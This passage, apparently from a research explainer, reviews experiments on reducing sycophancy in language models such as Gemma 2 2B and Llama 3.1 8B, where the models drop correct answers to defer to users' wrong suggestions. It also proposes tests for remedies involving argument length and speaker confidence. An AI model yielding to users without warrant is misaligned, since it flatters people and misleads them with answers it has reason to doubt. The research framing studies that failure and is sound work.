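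Experiments with related interventions have measured such losses. Gupta and colleagues, who found attention heads shared by several kinds of cue, cut Gemma 2 2B's attention to a user's suggestion by 90%. This removed 75% of the flips caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85% and 60%.

Shapira and colleagues instead set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, choosing them using only examples of unwarranted deference to users. The models became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers used examples with reliable sources to choose the weights, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% between two selections based on users. Deference to users and deference to sources therefore seem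 to have partly separate mechanisms, as Kumar and Chopra found, but share enough that weakening one can weaken the other.

It may be possible to separate unwarranted yielding from warranted correction more cleanly. Ma and colleagues computed a direction for each and removed their overlap before using them to steer the model. With the overlap removed, 10 of 36 settings improved responses to evidence without increasing unwarranted yielding, up from 5. They tested this on only one dataset.

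### Testing the remedies on length and confidence

The directions in these studies concern sources and users, and the consistency training used short suggestions. None of the experiments compared a plain argument with a padded copy before and after the remedy. A test could use three versions: the plain argument, a copy that repeats its reasons at greater length, and a copy with one new, sound reason. If the remedy worked, the padded copy would change the model's answer no more than the plain one, and the new reason would still have its full effect.

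The evidence on confidence is indirect. Mammen and colleagues wrote expert answers that sounded both more confident and more technical than their novice answers, and they tested the resulting direction only on named experts. Kumar and Chopra found that a "verified" source flipped more answers than a hedged suggestion did, but they did not report whether removing the authority direction narrowed that gap.

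A test of how a model responds to confidence should include cases where the speaker's tone is informative. Suppose the prompt includes a record showing that the speaker is as reliable as the forum writers in the earlier example, so that on yes-or-no questions "definitely" should add about 1.0 more to the log-odds than "I think". If the model starts with a difference of 3, a remedy should reduce it to 1. Reducing it to zero would teach the model to ignore useful information.
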